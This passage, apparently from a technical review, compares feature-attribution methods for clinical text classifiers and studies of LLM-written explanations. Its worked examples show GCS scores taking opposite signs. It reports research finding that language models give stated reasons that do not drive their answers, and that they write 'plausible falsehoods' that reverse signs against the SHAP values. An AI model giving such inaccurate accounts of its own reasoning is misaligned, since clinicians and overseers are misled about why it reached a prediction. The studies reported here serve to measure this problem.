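where the sum runs over the copies z, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that favours models with few features. The cost is one run per copy, and the researcher chooses how many to make.

The two-entry note has only four possible versions, so the fit can include all of them. A linear model has no interaction term and can't match all four predictions. The weights determine where it misses. Let w₂ be the weight of the intact note, w₁ the weight of each copy with one entry at its reference value, and w₀ the weight of the copy with both. Without the penalty, the best fit gives

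GCS score = −0.3 + 1.5 × (1/w₂ + 1/w₁) / (1/w₂ + 2/w₁ + 1/w₀)

The score for "sedated" has the same formula with −0.6 in place of −0.3.

| w₂ | w₁ | w₀ | "GCS 8" | "sedated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 | −0.30 | −0.60 |

If LIME weights all four notes equally, its coefficients equal the Shapley values. As the weight of the reference note falls towards 0, the linear model has to match only the other three predictions, which it can do exactly, and its coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. Between these two extremes, the sign of the GCS score depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance from the original note. This dependence is LIME's main weakness, because few readers of a LIME chart know which weighting produced it. Full-length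 notes also introduce sampling error, since even 1,000 altered copies are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, is the same regression with particular weights and no penalty. A copy that keeps k of the n features gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The intact note and the reference get infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly. For two features, w₁ is 0.5 and both 1/w₂ and 1/w₀ are 0, so the formula gives −0.3 + 1.5 × 2/4 = +0.45.

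### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the classifier. It moves from the reference to the patient's record in small steps, changing all the features together. At each step it takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-odds change with each feature, and it adds up the results:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

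Here x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient's record. In the example, G and S both equal α along the way, so the scores are

GCS 8: ∫₀¹ (1.2 − 1.5α) dα = 1.2 − 0.75 = +0.45

sedated: ∫₀¹ (0.9 − 1.5α) dα = 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15

These match the Shapley values. The GCS gradient is positive for the first 80% of the path and negative for the rest. A simpler method, gradient × input, uses only the gradient at the end of the path, which is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so it gives the leave-one-out score.

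Using the whole path also protects against saturation, where the prediction has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with a reference of 0 and a patient value of 1. The prediction rises by 0.993, but the gradient at the patient's value is only 0.034. Gradient × input would therefore give the feature a score of just 0.034, while integrated gradients gives it the full 0.993.

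Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. The exact scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the reference, so users can check whether they have used enough steps by comparing the approximate total with this difference. If the software takes the gradient at the end of each of 50 steps, the scores in the example are 0.435 and 0.135, and their sum of 0.57 is 5% too low.

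In a language model, the path runs through embeddings. Each word piece starts at a reference vector, such as that of a padding token, and moves towards its own vector. Its score is the sum of the scores for each dimension of that vector. The intermediate points on the path don't correspond to actual words, so the classifier's behaviour there may have little bearing on real notes.

The choice of reference is the method's main weakness. Sarpong and Commey report that changing the reference from all zeros to average values can reverse the sign of most features' scores for the same input. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, explained neural networks that use structured intensive-care data, not text. Their reference was a typical patient in the same unit. An empty record would have represented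 an impossible patient with a GCS and a blood pressure of 0.

Integrated gradients also can't explain a commercial model that returns only its answers. It doesn't work directly when boosted decision trees take the embeddings as input either, because trees have no useful gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works inside the network. It starts with the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

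Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, which is i's value times the weight of the connection. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance that reaches the input gives the impact scores. The calculation takes only one forward and one backward pass.

LRP can't start from the formula for the example, because it needs an actual network. One that produces the same four predictions has a hidden unit h = max(0, G + S − 1), which is 1 only when both entries are present, and the output

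log-odds = −2.0 + 1.2G + 0.9S − 1.5h

Excluding the constant −2.0, the total to pass back is 0.6. G receives +1.2 directly, S receives +0.9, and the hidden unit receives −1.5. G and S each contribute 1 to the hidden unit, so the rule above splits the −1.5 equally between them. The final score is 1.2 − 0.75 = +0.45 for the GCS and 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15 for sedation.

Some versions of LRP also give a share to the constant inside the hidden unit, the −1, and this seemingly minor programming choice changes the sign of both feature scores. The three contributions are then 1, 1 and −1, so their shares of the −1.5 are −1.5, −1.5 and +1.5. The GCS score becomes 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, the sedation score becomes −0.6, and the constant keeps +1.5.

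This dependence on the rule is LRP's main weakness. The basic rule is also unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 receives contributions of +1.00 and −0.99, it passes back +60 and −59.4. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator.

Transformers need further changes because their attention and normalisation layers change the total. *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) adapts LRP for X-MMP, a transformer that predicts death in hospital from notes, charted measurements and monitor signals. During the backward pass, the adapted method treats the attention weights and each normalisation layer's scaling factor as constants. These layers then behave like linear ones, so gradient × input keeps the total much closer to constant.

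### Attention weights

In a transformer, attention weights control how much information each token takes from every other token. The model already computes them to make its prediction, and many papers display them as explanations. But they are never negative, and each token's weights add up to 1, so they can't show whether "GCS 8" raised or lowered the risk. Sarpong and Commey also cite research in which very different attention patterns led to almost the same prediction. The weights also don't reflect the rest of the network, including the feed-forward layers and the connections that bypass attention.

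Combining attention with gradients addresses part of this. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) multiply each attention weight in the last layer by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The product can be positive or negative and is specific to one category.

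### Two correct scores with opposite signs

The table compares the methods on the two-entry example and gives their cost for a note with 400 features.

| Method | "GCS 8" | "sedated" | Sum | Cost for 400 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.90 | 401 runs |
| Shapley values | +0.45 | +0.15 | +0.60 | About 10^120 runs if exact, 160,000 with a full partition tree |
| LIME | −0.30 to +0.45 | −0.60 to +0.15 | −0.90 to +0.60 | One run per copy, often 500 or 1,000 |
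| Integrated gradients | +0.45 | +0.15 | +0.60 | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| LRP | +0.45 or −0.30 | +0.15 or −0.60 | +0.60 or −0.90 | One forward and backward pass |

Both −0.3 and +0.45 are valid scores for this patient's GCS of 8. The leave-one-out score is negative because it compares this patient with an equally sedated patient whose GCS is 15, and the classifier predicts a lower risk for this patient (20%) than for the other (25%). The Shapley value divides the whole difference between this patient's prediction and the reference prediction among the features. Half the weight in the share given to GCS comes from a patient who isn't sedated, for whom a GCS of 8 raises the predicted risk from 12% to 31%.

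In this classifier, the predicted risk would rise if the patient's GCS improved and the sedation continued, though a doctor could easily take +0.45 to mean that it would fall. Leave-one-out scores correctly show the rise, but they can't explain why the patient's risk is above the reference, since both are negative. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method can have every property people reasonably want from an impact score, including adding up to the total and faithfully describing the classifier's behaviour. A third option is to give the interaction its own bar. The chart would then show +1.2 for the GCS, +0.9 for sedation and −1.5 for the combination, although a real note has far too many pairs of words to show them all.

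### The removal test

Nobody knows the true impact scores of a real clinical classifier, so researchers usually test faithfulness by removing the top-scoring features, as Miok and colleagues did with the kidney-stone notes. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should change more than it does after random removal. The test has two common measures. With m as the classifier's confidence in its original prediction,

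comprehensiveness = m(full note) − m(note without the top features)

sufficiency = m(full note) − m(top features alone)

A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the top features, and low sufficiency, because those features alone almost reproduce it. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models outside medicine, calculates both measures for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Papers differ on whether low or high sufficiency indicates faithfulness. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), for example, describes a faithful explanation as high on both measures.

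Li and colleagues ran the test in reverse on X-MMP. They used data from 4,729 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, of which 10.2% ended in death. For clinical notes, they used a transformer that took up to 512 words from the first 24 hours of each stay. They removed the words with the smallest absolute scores first and tracked the AUROC as they removed more text. A good method leaves the important words until last, so a larger area under the curve of AUROC against the amount of text removed is better.

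| Order of removal | Area under the AUROC curve |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.705 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.712 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.731 |
| LRP without the changes for transformers | 0.744 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.755 |
| Li and colleagues' version of LRP | 0.755 |

With the notes intact, the AUROC was 0.786. Attention combined across layers did barely better than chance, and both attention methods did worse than the three that use gradients. Li and colleagues describe their method as the best overall, but on clinical notes it only tied with integrated gradients. The test set contained 121 deaths and the table has no margins of error, so the 0.011 gap between the two versions of LRP could well be chance. Attention came much closer to the other methods on charted measurements, which the researchers attribute to that part of the model having fewer layers.

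Newer removal tests on real clinical notes are scarce and small, and those of Miok and colleagues compared only versions of LIME.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, not text. They trained three neural networks on each of three tasks, explained about 1,000 samples per task, and scored each method by multiplying comprehensiveness by 1 minus sufficiency. Integrated gradients and SHAP beat a random ranking in all nine combinations of network and task. LIME did worse than random in three, though it used only 200 altered copies per patient. Attention weighted by gradients was possible in six combinations and beat integrated gradients in four. Attention can therefore be a good basis for an explanation, even though the raw weights are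 a poor explanation by themselves.

Fan and colleagues also measured speed. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in their mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. They conclude that SHAP and LIME are infeasible for such data. That holds for whole hospital populations, but 300 hours is about eight seconds per sample, which seems tolerable for a doctor looking at one patient.

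A removal test that ranks features by absolute score can't check whether a method gets the signs right. If a method got every sign wrong, the order of removal would stay the same, and so would the result. Li and colleagues' figures therefore show which methods find influential words, but not which ones get the direction right.

Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, does take signs into account. It compares the change that the scores predict for each removal with the change that actually occurs, and averages the squared differences. In the two-entry example, there are three possible removals:

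| Entries removed | Full record minus reduced record | Leave-one-out prediction | Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GCS 8" | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.45 |
| "sedated" | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.15 |
| Both | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

If the test uses all three removals equally often, the Shapley values score better, with an infidelity of 0.375 against 0.75 for leave-one-out. If only one removal in ten takes out both entries, leave-one-out scores better, with 0.225 against 0.506. The test can't show which sign is right, because its result depends on how often each removal is used, and the two methods differ on that same choice.

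Removal also produces unnatural text, which can lower the prediction by itself. One remedy is to remove the top features from all the training data, train a new classifier and see how much accuracy it loses compared with random removal. This takes a lot of computation, because every point on the curve requires more training. It also measures how much information the features carry for a new classifier, which may differ from how the original one used them. Measures of faithfulness also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which methods that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

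### How often methods disagree

The most direct evidence on medical text comes from Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, who used DeBERTa-v3, an encoder not trained on their task, to sort abstracts of medical papers into five disease categories. They explained the results with SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and attention × gradient. For each method, they listed the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores. They compared each pair of lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no tokens in common.

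The average index was 0.27. Two lists of 20 with that index share eight or nine tokens, whereas two random lists from a 200-token text would share about two. The methods' lists overlap far more than they would by chance but still differ on more than half of their tokens. SHAP and LIME agreed most, with an average of 0.31, and SHAP and attention × gradient agreed least, with an average of 0.19.

The study compared the methods on only five abstracts, one per category. For SHAP and LIME, the index ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the abstract, so the ranking of the pairs is unreliable. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more when the classifier performs well. Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for the vague category of general pathological conditions, where the classifier found only 6% of the abstracts, but one abstract per category is weak support. Some of the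 disagreement may come from the set-up, since occlusion measured changes in probability and gradient × input used the score before it was converted to a probability. The lists also ignore signs, so two methods can agree perfectly on this index even if they give the same features opposite signs.

Studies of structured hospital records give mixed results. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used data from two Australian hospitals to predict readmission in children and deterioration in adults. It compared cohort-wide feature rankings from SHAP, logistic regression coefficients and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. Agreement was generally poor to moderate. For deterioration, the patient's level of consciousness ranked first in deep Taylor decomposition but outside the top five in the other two rankings.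 Only oxygen saturation was in all three top fives. The rankings appear to come from three different models, so some of the disagreement probably reflects what each model had learned rather than how each method scored the features.

Pardo and colleagues avoided that problem by applying integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP to the same networks, with data from four intensive-care databases. They report that the three methods "agreed strongly" on predictions of death. But for a model that predicted discharge and reacted only weakly to any of its inputs, the methods agreed on the main features, including blood pressure and the GCS, and disagreed on the minor ones. The networks had only 16 input variables, and the explanations used a typical patient as the reference. Both probably made agreement easier than it would be for a note with hundreds of words.

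Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison, from outside medicine, of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They argue that many such disagreements reveal little about the classifier because the methods were measuring different things. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, replacements and reference. Researchers should then repeat each calculation with more samples or steps to rule out approximation error before treating a disagreement as real.

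The scores of −0.3 and +0.45 for "GCS 8" would both pass all of these checks. Both are exact and use the same log-odds, two features and reference. They differ only in whether they include the comparison with an unsedated patient.

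## Explanations written by a language model

The methods described so far give the doctor only a chart of numbers. Researchers have begun using language models for part of the explanation in three ways, each of which needs its own test of faithfulness.

| What the language model does | Example | What would make it faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Alters another classifier's input and scores the features | It masks "GCS 8", gets the classifier's new prediction and writes down a score | The classifier's predictions change as the scores imply when a researcher removes the features |
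| Puts the scores or data behind another model's prediction into prose | It turns "GCS 8: −0.4" into a sentence | The prose matches the scores in sign and order, and the scores are faithful to the classifier |
| Names the features behind its own prediction | It predicts a 4% risk of death and gives the patient's youth as a reason | Changing the patient's age changes the language model's own answer in the stated direction |

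### Plausible and faithful explanations

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to its reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the feature scores. Patient B's "GCS 8" scored −0.4. The sentence "the low GCS raises this patient's risk" is plausible, because a low GCS usually means a worse outlook, but it is unfaithful to the score. "The GCS of 8 lowers the predicted risk" is faithful, but many doctors would assume it was a typing error.

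High plausibility scores are therefore weak evidence that a narrative gets the signs of feature impacts right. In *NEURON* (2026), clinical narratives written from SHAP values scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, while the SHAP output alone scored 0.558. The narratives also covered 94% of the total SHAP weight, but a narrative only has to mention a feature to cover it. A narrative that gave the wrong direction for Patient B's GCS could still do well on both measures.

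A written explanation can't be more faithful than the scores it describes, and it can obscure how they were calculated. Leave-one-out and Shapley values gave the sedated patient's "GCS 8" opposite signs, so an accurate sentence about either score could mislead a reader who didn't know which comparison produced it.

### GPT-4o as a scoring method

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could explain a classifier's decisions in place of SHAP. The classifier was BioLinkBERT, an encoder fine-tuned to judge whether a medical study used rigorous methods. The inputs were 200 research articles, not patient notes. The researchers deliberately included many uncertain cases, and the classifier got 70.5% of the 200 articles right.

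GPT-4o could call a function that masked any tokens it selected and returned the classifier's new prediction. It was instructed to mask each token alone, then try ten rounds of 10 to 30 combinations, and finally score each token. One version received only the tokens' positions, while the other also received the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigour.

The researchers ran a removal test on the positive and negative tokens separately, masking the strongest first. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of rigour. A positive number means the probability moved in the direction the scores implied.

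| Method | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, positions and tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did far worse overall. Masking the tokens it had scored as negative, meaning evidence against rigour, should have made the classifier more confident of rigour, but made it less confident. Both versions also gave "pilot" a positive score, although SHAP, integrated gradients and the human criteria all count it against a study. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had simply swapped plus and minus, but reversing every sign made the overall results worse (−0.019 and −0.028).

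The failure is surprising, because the prompt already contained every token's leave-one-out change from the first round of masking. A short program could have copied those numbers as scores. Newer language models may well handle the task better, but there is little reason to use one for arithmetic. GPT-4o was the slowest of the methods and cost about a dollar per article.

### Prose about another model's prediction

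In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to explain predictions of death in intensive care. The predictions came from XGBoost, a boosted decision tree model trained on tabular data from 2,353 ICU stays (AUROC 0.855). The language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, received the patient's data from the first 24 hours and the predicted risk, but not the SHAP values. Its explanations were therefore guesses about which features had affected the prediction.

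The researchers compared a single prompt with a pipeline of four prompts for interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, weighing possible diagnoses and writing the final text. Both methods produced explanations for 38 patients, but only 14 of them had SHAP values and a usable explanation from each method.

| Measure | Single prompt | Four-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP features (Jaccard index) | 0.171 | 0.077 |
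| Grounding in guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Agreement with the predicted risk category | 92.9% | 78.6% |

Two lists of three features that share one item have a Jaccard index of 0.2, so even the better average is low. With the single prompt, half of the explanations mentioned none of XGBoost's top three features. The pipeline's explanations drew much more on guidelines, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with 14 patients. Their lower agreement with SHAP could be due to chance, since the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. Either way, reasoning that looked more clinical did not bring the explanations closer to what XGBoost had used.

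Zhu, Xie and colleagues call the last measure "direction consistency". It records whether the explanation as a whole fits the predicted level of risk, so an explanation could pass even if it gives the wrong sign for the GCS. The difference between 92.9% and 78.6% is only two patients.

### Reasons for the model's own prediction

A language model that predicts an outcome itself can list reasons for the prediction in the same answer. Researchers often compare these lists with SHAP values from a separately trained model, which can show whether the two models appear to rely on the same features but not whether the listed reasons are what led to the language model's prediction.

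*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compared XGBoost with GPT-5.3 Instant at predicting in-hospital death among intensive care patients with spontaneous bleeding in the brain. The test group had 435 patients, each with 18 structured variables, and 86 of them died in hospital. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.913. GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model with no training on the task, reached 0.861 to 0.874 depending on the prompt, and also ranked the 18 variables by importance.

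The four rank correlations between GPT-5.3's rankings and the SHAP ranking ranged from 0.319 to 0.474, and only the highest was statistically significant. The GCS motor score was near the bottom of the SHAP ranking, but GPT-5.3 consistently placed it among the more important variables, which medical textbooks would support. The motor score probably added little to XGBoost's predictions because eye opening, pupil reactions and limb strength carried much of the same information. The rankings don't show whether a variable raised or lowered risk, and GPT-5.3 produced only one ranking per prompt, so the study can't show how either model used a particular patient's GCS.

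Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, did compare directions. Their task was to predict acute kidney injury from structured MIMIC-IV records. XGBoost and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, each gave their top five features for 300 hospital stays. The researchers summarised the difference as an Attribution Disagreement Score:

ADS = 1 − τ

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two lists, and a feature missing from one list gets rank 6 there. The score runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones. Like the Jaccard index, it ignores the signs of the features' impacts, so Dasula and colleagues also report how often the two models gave the same direction to features that appear on both lists.

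| What Qwen got | ADS | Same direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 1.54 | 60% | 49% |
| Record and XGBoost's top SHAP features | 0.88 | 99.9% | 52% |
| Record and four solved examples | 1.40 | 44% | 68% |
| Record, SHAP features and examples | 0.38 | 100% | 75% |

Without the SHAP features, the lists shared only one or two features out of five on average, so the figures of 60% and 44% are based on few comparisons per patient. When given only the record, Qwen identified none of the patients with kidney injury, which suggests it gave the same answer for every patient. If so, the features it named made no difference to its predictions.

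When the SHAP features were added, Qwen's explanations agreed almost perfectly with SHAP on direction, but its accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption" because Qwen repeated the explanations of XGBoost's predictions but barely changed its own predictions. Anyone who judged Qwen's explanations by their agreement with SHAP would have rated them highly, even though they described XGBoost rather than Qwen.

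A proper test of faithfulness has to examine the language model's own behaviour. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) calculated SHAP values for language models on financial tables. The models' stated direction for each feature matched those values only a little more than half the time. The comparison used one overall direction per feature, so it couldn't capture a value that raises the prediction for one person and lowers it for another.

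Tests on medical questions remove a model's stated reasons to see whether its answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and blanked out the steps of each model's reasoning one at a time. Removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, according to a review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), anatomical terms were the most faithful type of cited evidence, but only 31.8% of them affected the answer. These figures probably understate the role of the reasons somewhat, because removing a step may not change the answer if another step repeats it, just as deleting one mention of "GCS 8" from a note may have no effect if the note contains a second.

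*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations do help other models predict how a language model will answer altered versions of a case. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were so misleading that every predicting model got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two very small models. Self-explanations are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about a prediction, but a poor substitute for changing the GCS in the record and running the model again.

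### Textbook reasons for reversed signs

Language models learn from text in which a low GCS is nearly always a bad sign. When a language model explains a negative score for "GCS 8", it may wrongly write that the low GCS raises the risk, and the sentence will look right to any doctor who doesn't check the feature-impact chart. The error would hide the unexpected negative score, which should have prompted the doctor to ask why. None of the four 2026 studies on GPT-4o, intensive care, brain haemorrhage and kidney injury tested for this error directly.

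The most direct test, by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, was outside medicine. They gave four language models SHAP tables about football matches, credit applications and school results, and asked for short narratives. In one version, they reversed every sign and the order of the features without telling the models, so that scoring goals might appear to hurt a team's chance of an award. The narratives should have repeated the reversed signs, but 15% to 31% of the signs, depending on the model, appeared in their original direction. With unaltered tables, the models got about 1% to 4% of signs wrong. In the school data, the model's text most often departed from the table on past class failures, where the reversed sign was especially hard to justify.

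Those signs were artificial, and the language models happened to restore the true ones. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found the same tendency with real SHAP values, where it causes errors. Five language models explained unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education for 100 people in each of four datasets. The share of correct signs ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most errors were "plausible falsehoods", the paper's term for statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values.

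In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, giving the reason that longer experience goes with commitment. The stronger models also make errors that the average doesn't show. Three values in the credit data, including having no checking account, sound bad but scored as favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described these correctly only 80% to 94% of the time.

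In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The predicted outcome therefore seems to influence the text, in addition to general knowledge. In a clinical setting, this error would be most likely for a patient with a high predicted risk whose "GCS 8" has a negative score, because both the prediction and general knowledge would lead the language model to write that GCS 8 raised the risk.

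The best clinical evidence comes from *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026). Its classifier used scans, biomarkers and cognitive tests, rather than clinical notes, to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Four language models turned the classifier's signed scores into reports for physicians. With a fixed template, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were correct in 74%, 88% and 92% of their statements about direction, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made two errors in 4,228 statements across all the prompts.

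That result suggests that a strong current model can copy signs almost perfectly, but the judges that counted the errors were also Claude models, although a physician had confirmed the sample annotations used to check them. Kamalov also doesn't report separate results for scores that contradict medical expectations, where Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the stronger models made errors. None of these experiments used clinical notes or compared narratives for two patients with the same value and opposite scores. The two invented charts for "GCS 8" would make a simple test of this kind.

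Automatic checking can help if it finds the relevant claims. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the draft for comparison with the SHAP table, and another turns the mismatches into corrections. Kamalov tried a checker based on fixed rules. A physician reviewed 50 reports and found a wrong direction or a wrong fact about the patient in 27, but the checker flagged none of them. It had found statements about direction in only three of the reports, because prose often conveys direction through a heading or the layout of a list. A simpler safeguard is to have ordinary software print the signed score next to each sentence, so a doctor can see when the two disagree.

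## How the arithmetic can give one value opposite signs

A negative score for "GCS 8" can occur even when the classifier and the scoring method are working correctly. The sign can reverse because of an interaction with another entry, a different reference, a correlation between entries or a different outcome on the chart. Only an interaction requires the classifier to respond differently to the same GCS in two patients. The other three can reverse the sign even if the classifier gives every GCS point the same fixed weight.

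### Interaction with another entry

The invented classifier used to compare scoring methods had two entries, "GCS 8" (G) and "sedated" (S), and an interaction of −1.5. If the interaction doubles to −3.0, the formula becomes

log-odds = −2.0 + 1.2G + 0.9S − 3.0GS

The reference is still a patient with "GCS 15" and no sedation.

| Note | Log-odds | Risk of death | Shapley value of "GCS 8" | Leave-one-out score of "GCS 8" |
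|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GCS 8" | −0.8 | 31% | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| "GCS 8, sedated" | −2.9 | 5% | −0.3 | −1.8 |

In the unsedated patient, only the GCS differs from the reference, so its impact is the full +1.2. In the sedated patient, the GCS changes the log-odds by +1.2 if it is added before "sedated" and by 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8 if it is added afterwards, so its impact is the average, −0.3.

The same steps give the general conditions. Let b be the main effect of "GCS 8" and d its interaction with "sedated":

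unsedated patient, either method: b

sedated patient, leave-one-out: b + d

sedated patient, Shapley: [b + (b + d)] / 2 = b + d/2

If b is positive, the leave-one-out score is negative when d is below −b, and the Shapley value is negative when d is below −2b. With b = 1.2, the thresholds are −1.2 and −2.4. The original interaction of −1.5 lies between them, so the two methods gave opposite signs for the sedated patient. An interaction of −3.0 is below both thresholds, so both methods give a negative sign. If the interaction required three entries together, such as "GCS 8", "sedated" and "intubated", each entry's Shapley value would include a third of it, and the Shapley threshold would be −3b.

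With an interaction of −2.4, the Shapley value of "GCS 8" is 0, even though it raises the log-odds by 1.2 in one order and lowers them by 1.2 in the other. Near this point, the sign can depend on whether the calculation uses log-odds or probabilities. With an interaction of −2.5, the Shapley value is −0.05 in log-odds. In probabilities, the two changes are about +19 and −17 percentage points, and the Shapley value is +1.2 points.

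*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) studies such effects in models that take tabular data, not text. It measures a feature's standalone effect by inserting the patient's value into other people's records, and its in-context effect by replacing the value in the patient's own record. If the two effects have opposite signs, Oh calls the feature "reversed". This label compares two effects for one patient rather than the scores of two patients, but the cause is the same: one feature's effect depends on the value of another. In one of the test functions, 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, the slope with respect to x₁ is 2 − 3x₂, so raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is below two thirds and lowers it when x₂ is above two thirds.

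An interaction can change sign without reversing the whole effect. In Oh's model of medical insurance costs, the interaction part of smoking's effect averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more and −$8,804 for smokers with a lower BMI. In the lower-BMI group, the interaction weakened the effect of smoking but did not reverse it. An ordinary chart doesn't separate the interaction from the rest of the effect. Across four datasets, Oh's method gave different labels to 45% to 57% of the pairs of entries with almost identical SHAP values.

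Dividing interactions equally is also a choice. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) examines a heart disease model that uses tabular data and compares a record the model classes as healthy with one it classes as diseased. Cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an exercise ECG measurement share an interaction. An equal split gives each +0.0034. The paper's own rule, which accounts for the path between the two records, gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two +0.0069 and +0.0077. Both sets add up to 0.0102. The paper calls the equal split a medical misattribution, but the model's output is the same under either rule, so the output alone can't show which division is right.

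Without interactions between features, the same value cannot raise risk in one patient and lower it in another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares a linear model with a decision tree that combines two features. A feature's SHAP value depends only on its own value and its mean in the linear model, but also depends on the other feature in the tree.

### Why language models interact by default

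Negation is the clearest case in clinical text. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), an early paper on scoring combinations of features, argues that negation should appear as an interaction between words. Suppose, in another invented classifier, that "bleeding" alone adds 0.8 to the log-odds, "no" alone adds nothing, and "no bleeding" lowers them by 0.4. The interaction is then −1.2, and the Shapley values are

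bleeding: 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2

no: 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

The chart would show "bleeding" raising the risk for a patient whose note rules bleeding out. A leave-one-out chart would give the same word −0.4.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from film reviews. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, but don't show that the positive sentiment comes from the combination. The paper's method searches for a small number of influential word combinations. It can handle about 1,000 features, but an input of that length requires tens of thousands of model runs. In tests on three datasets, none of them clinical, it reproduced the outputs of language models on altered text up to 20% better than single-word scores did.

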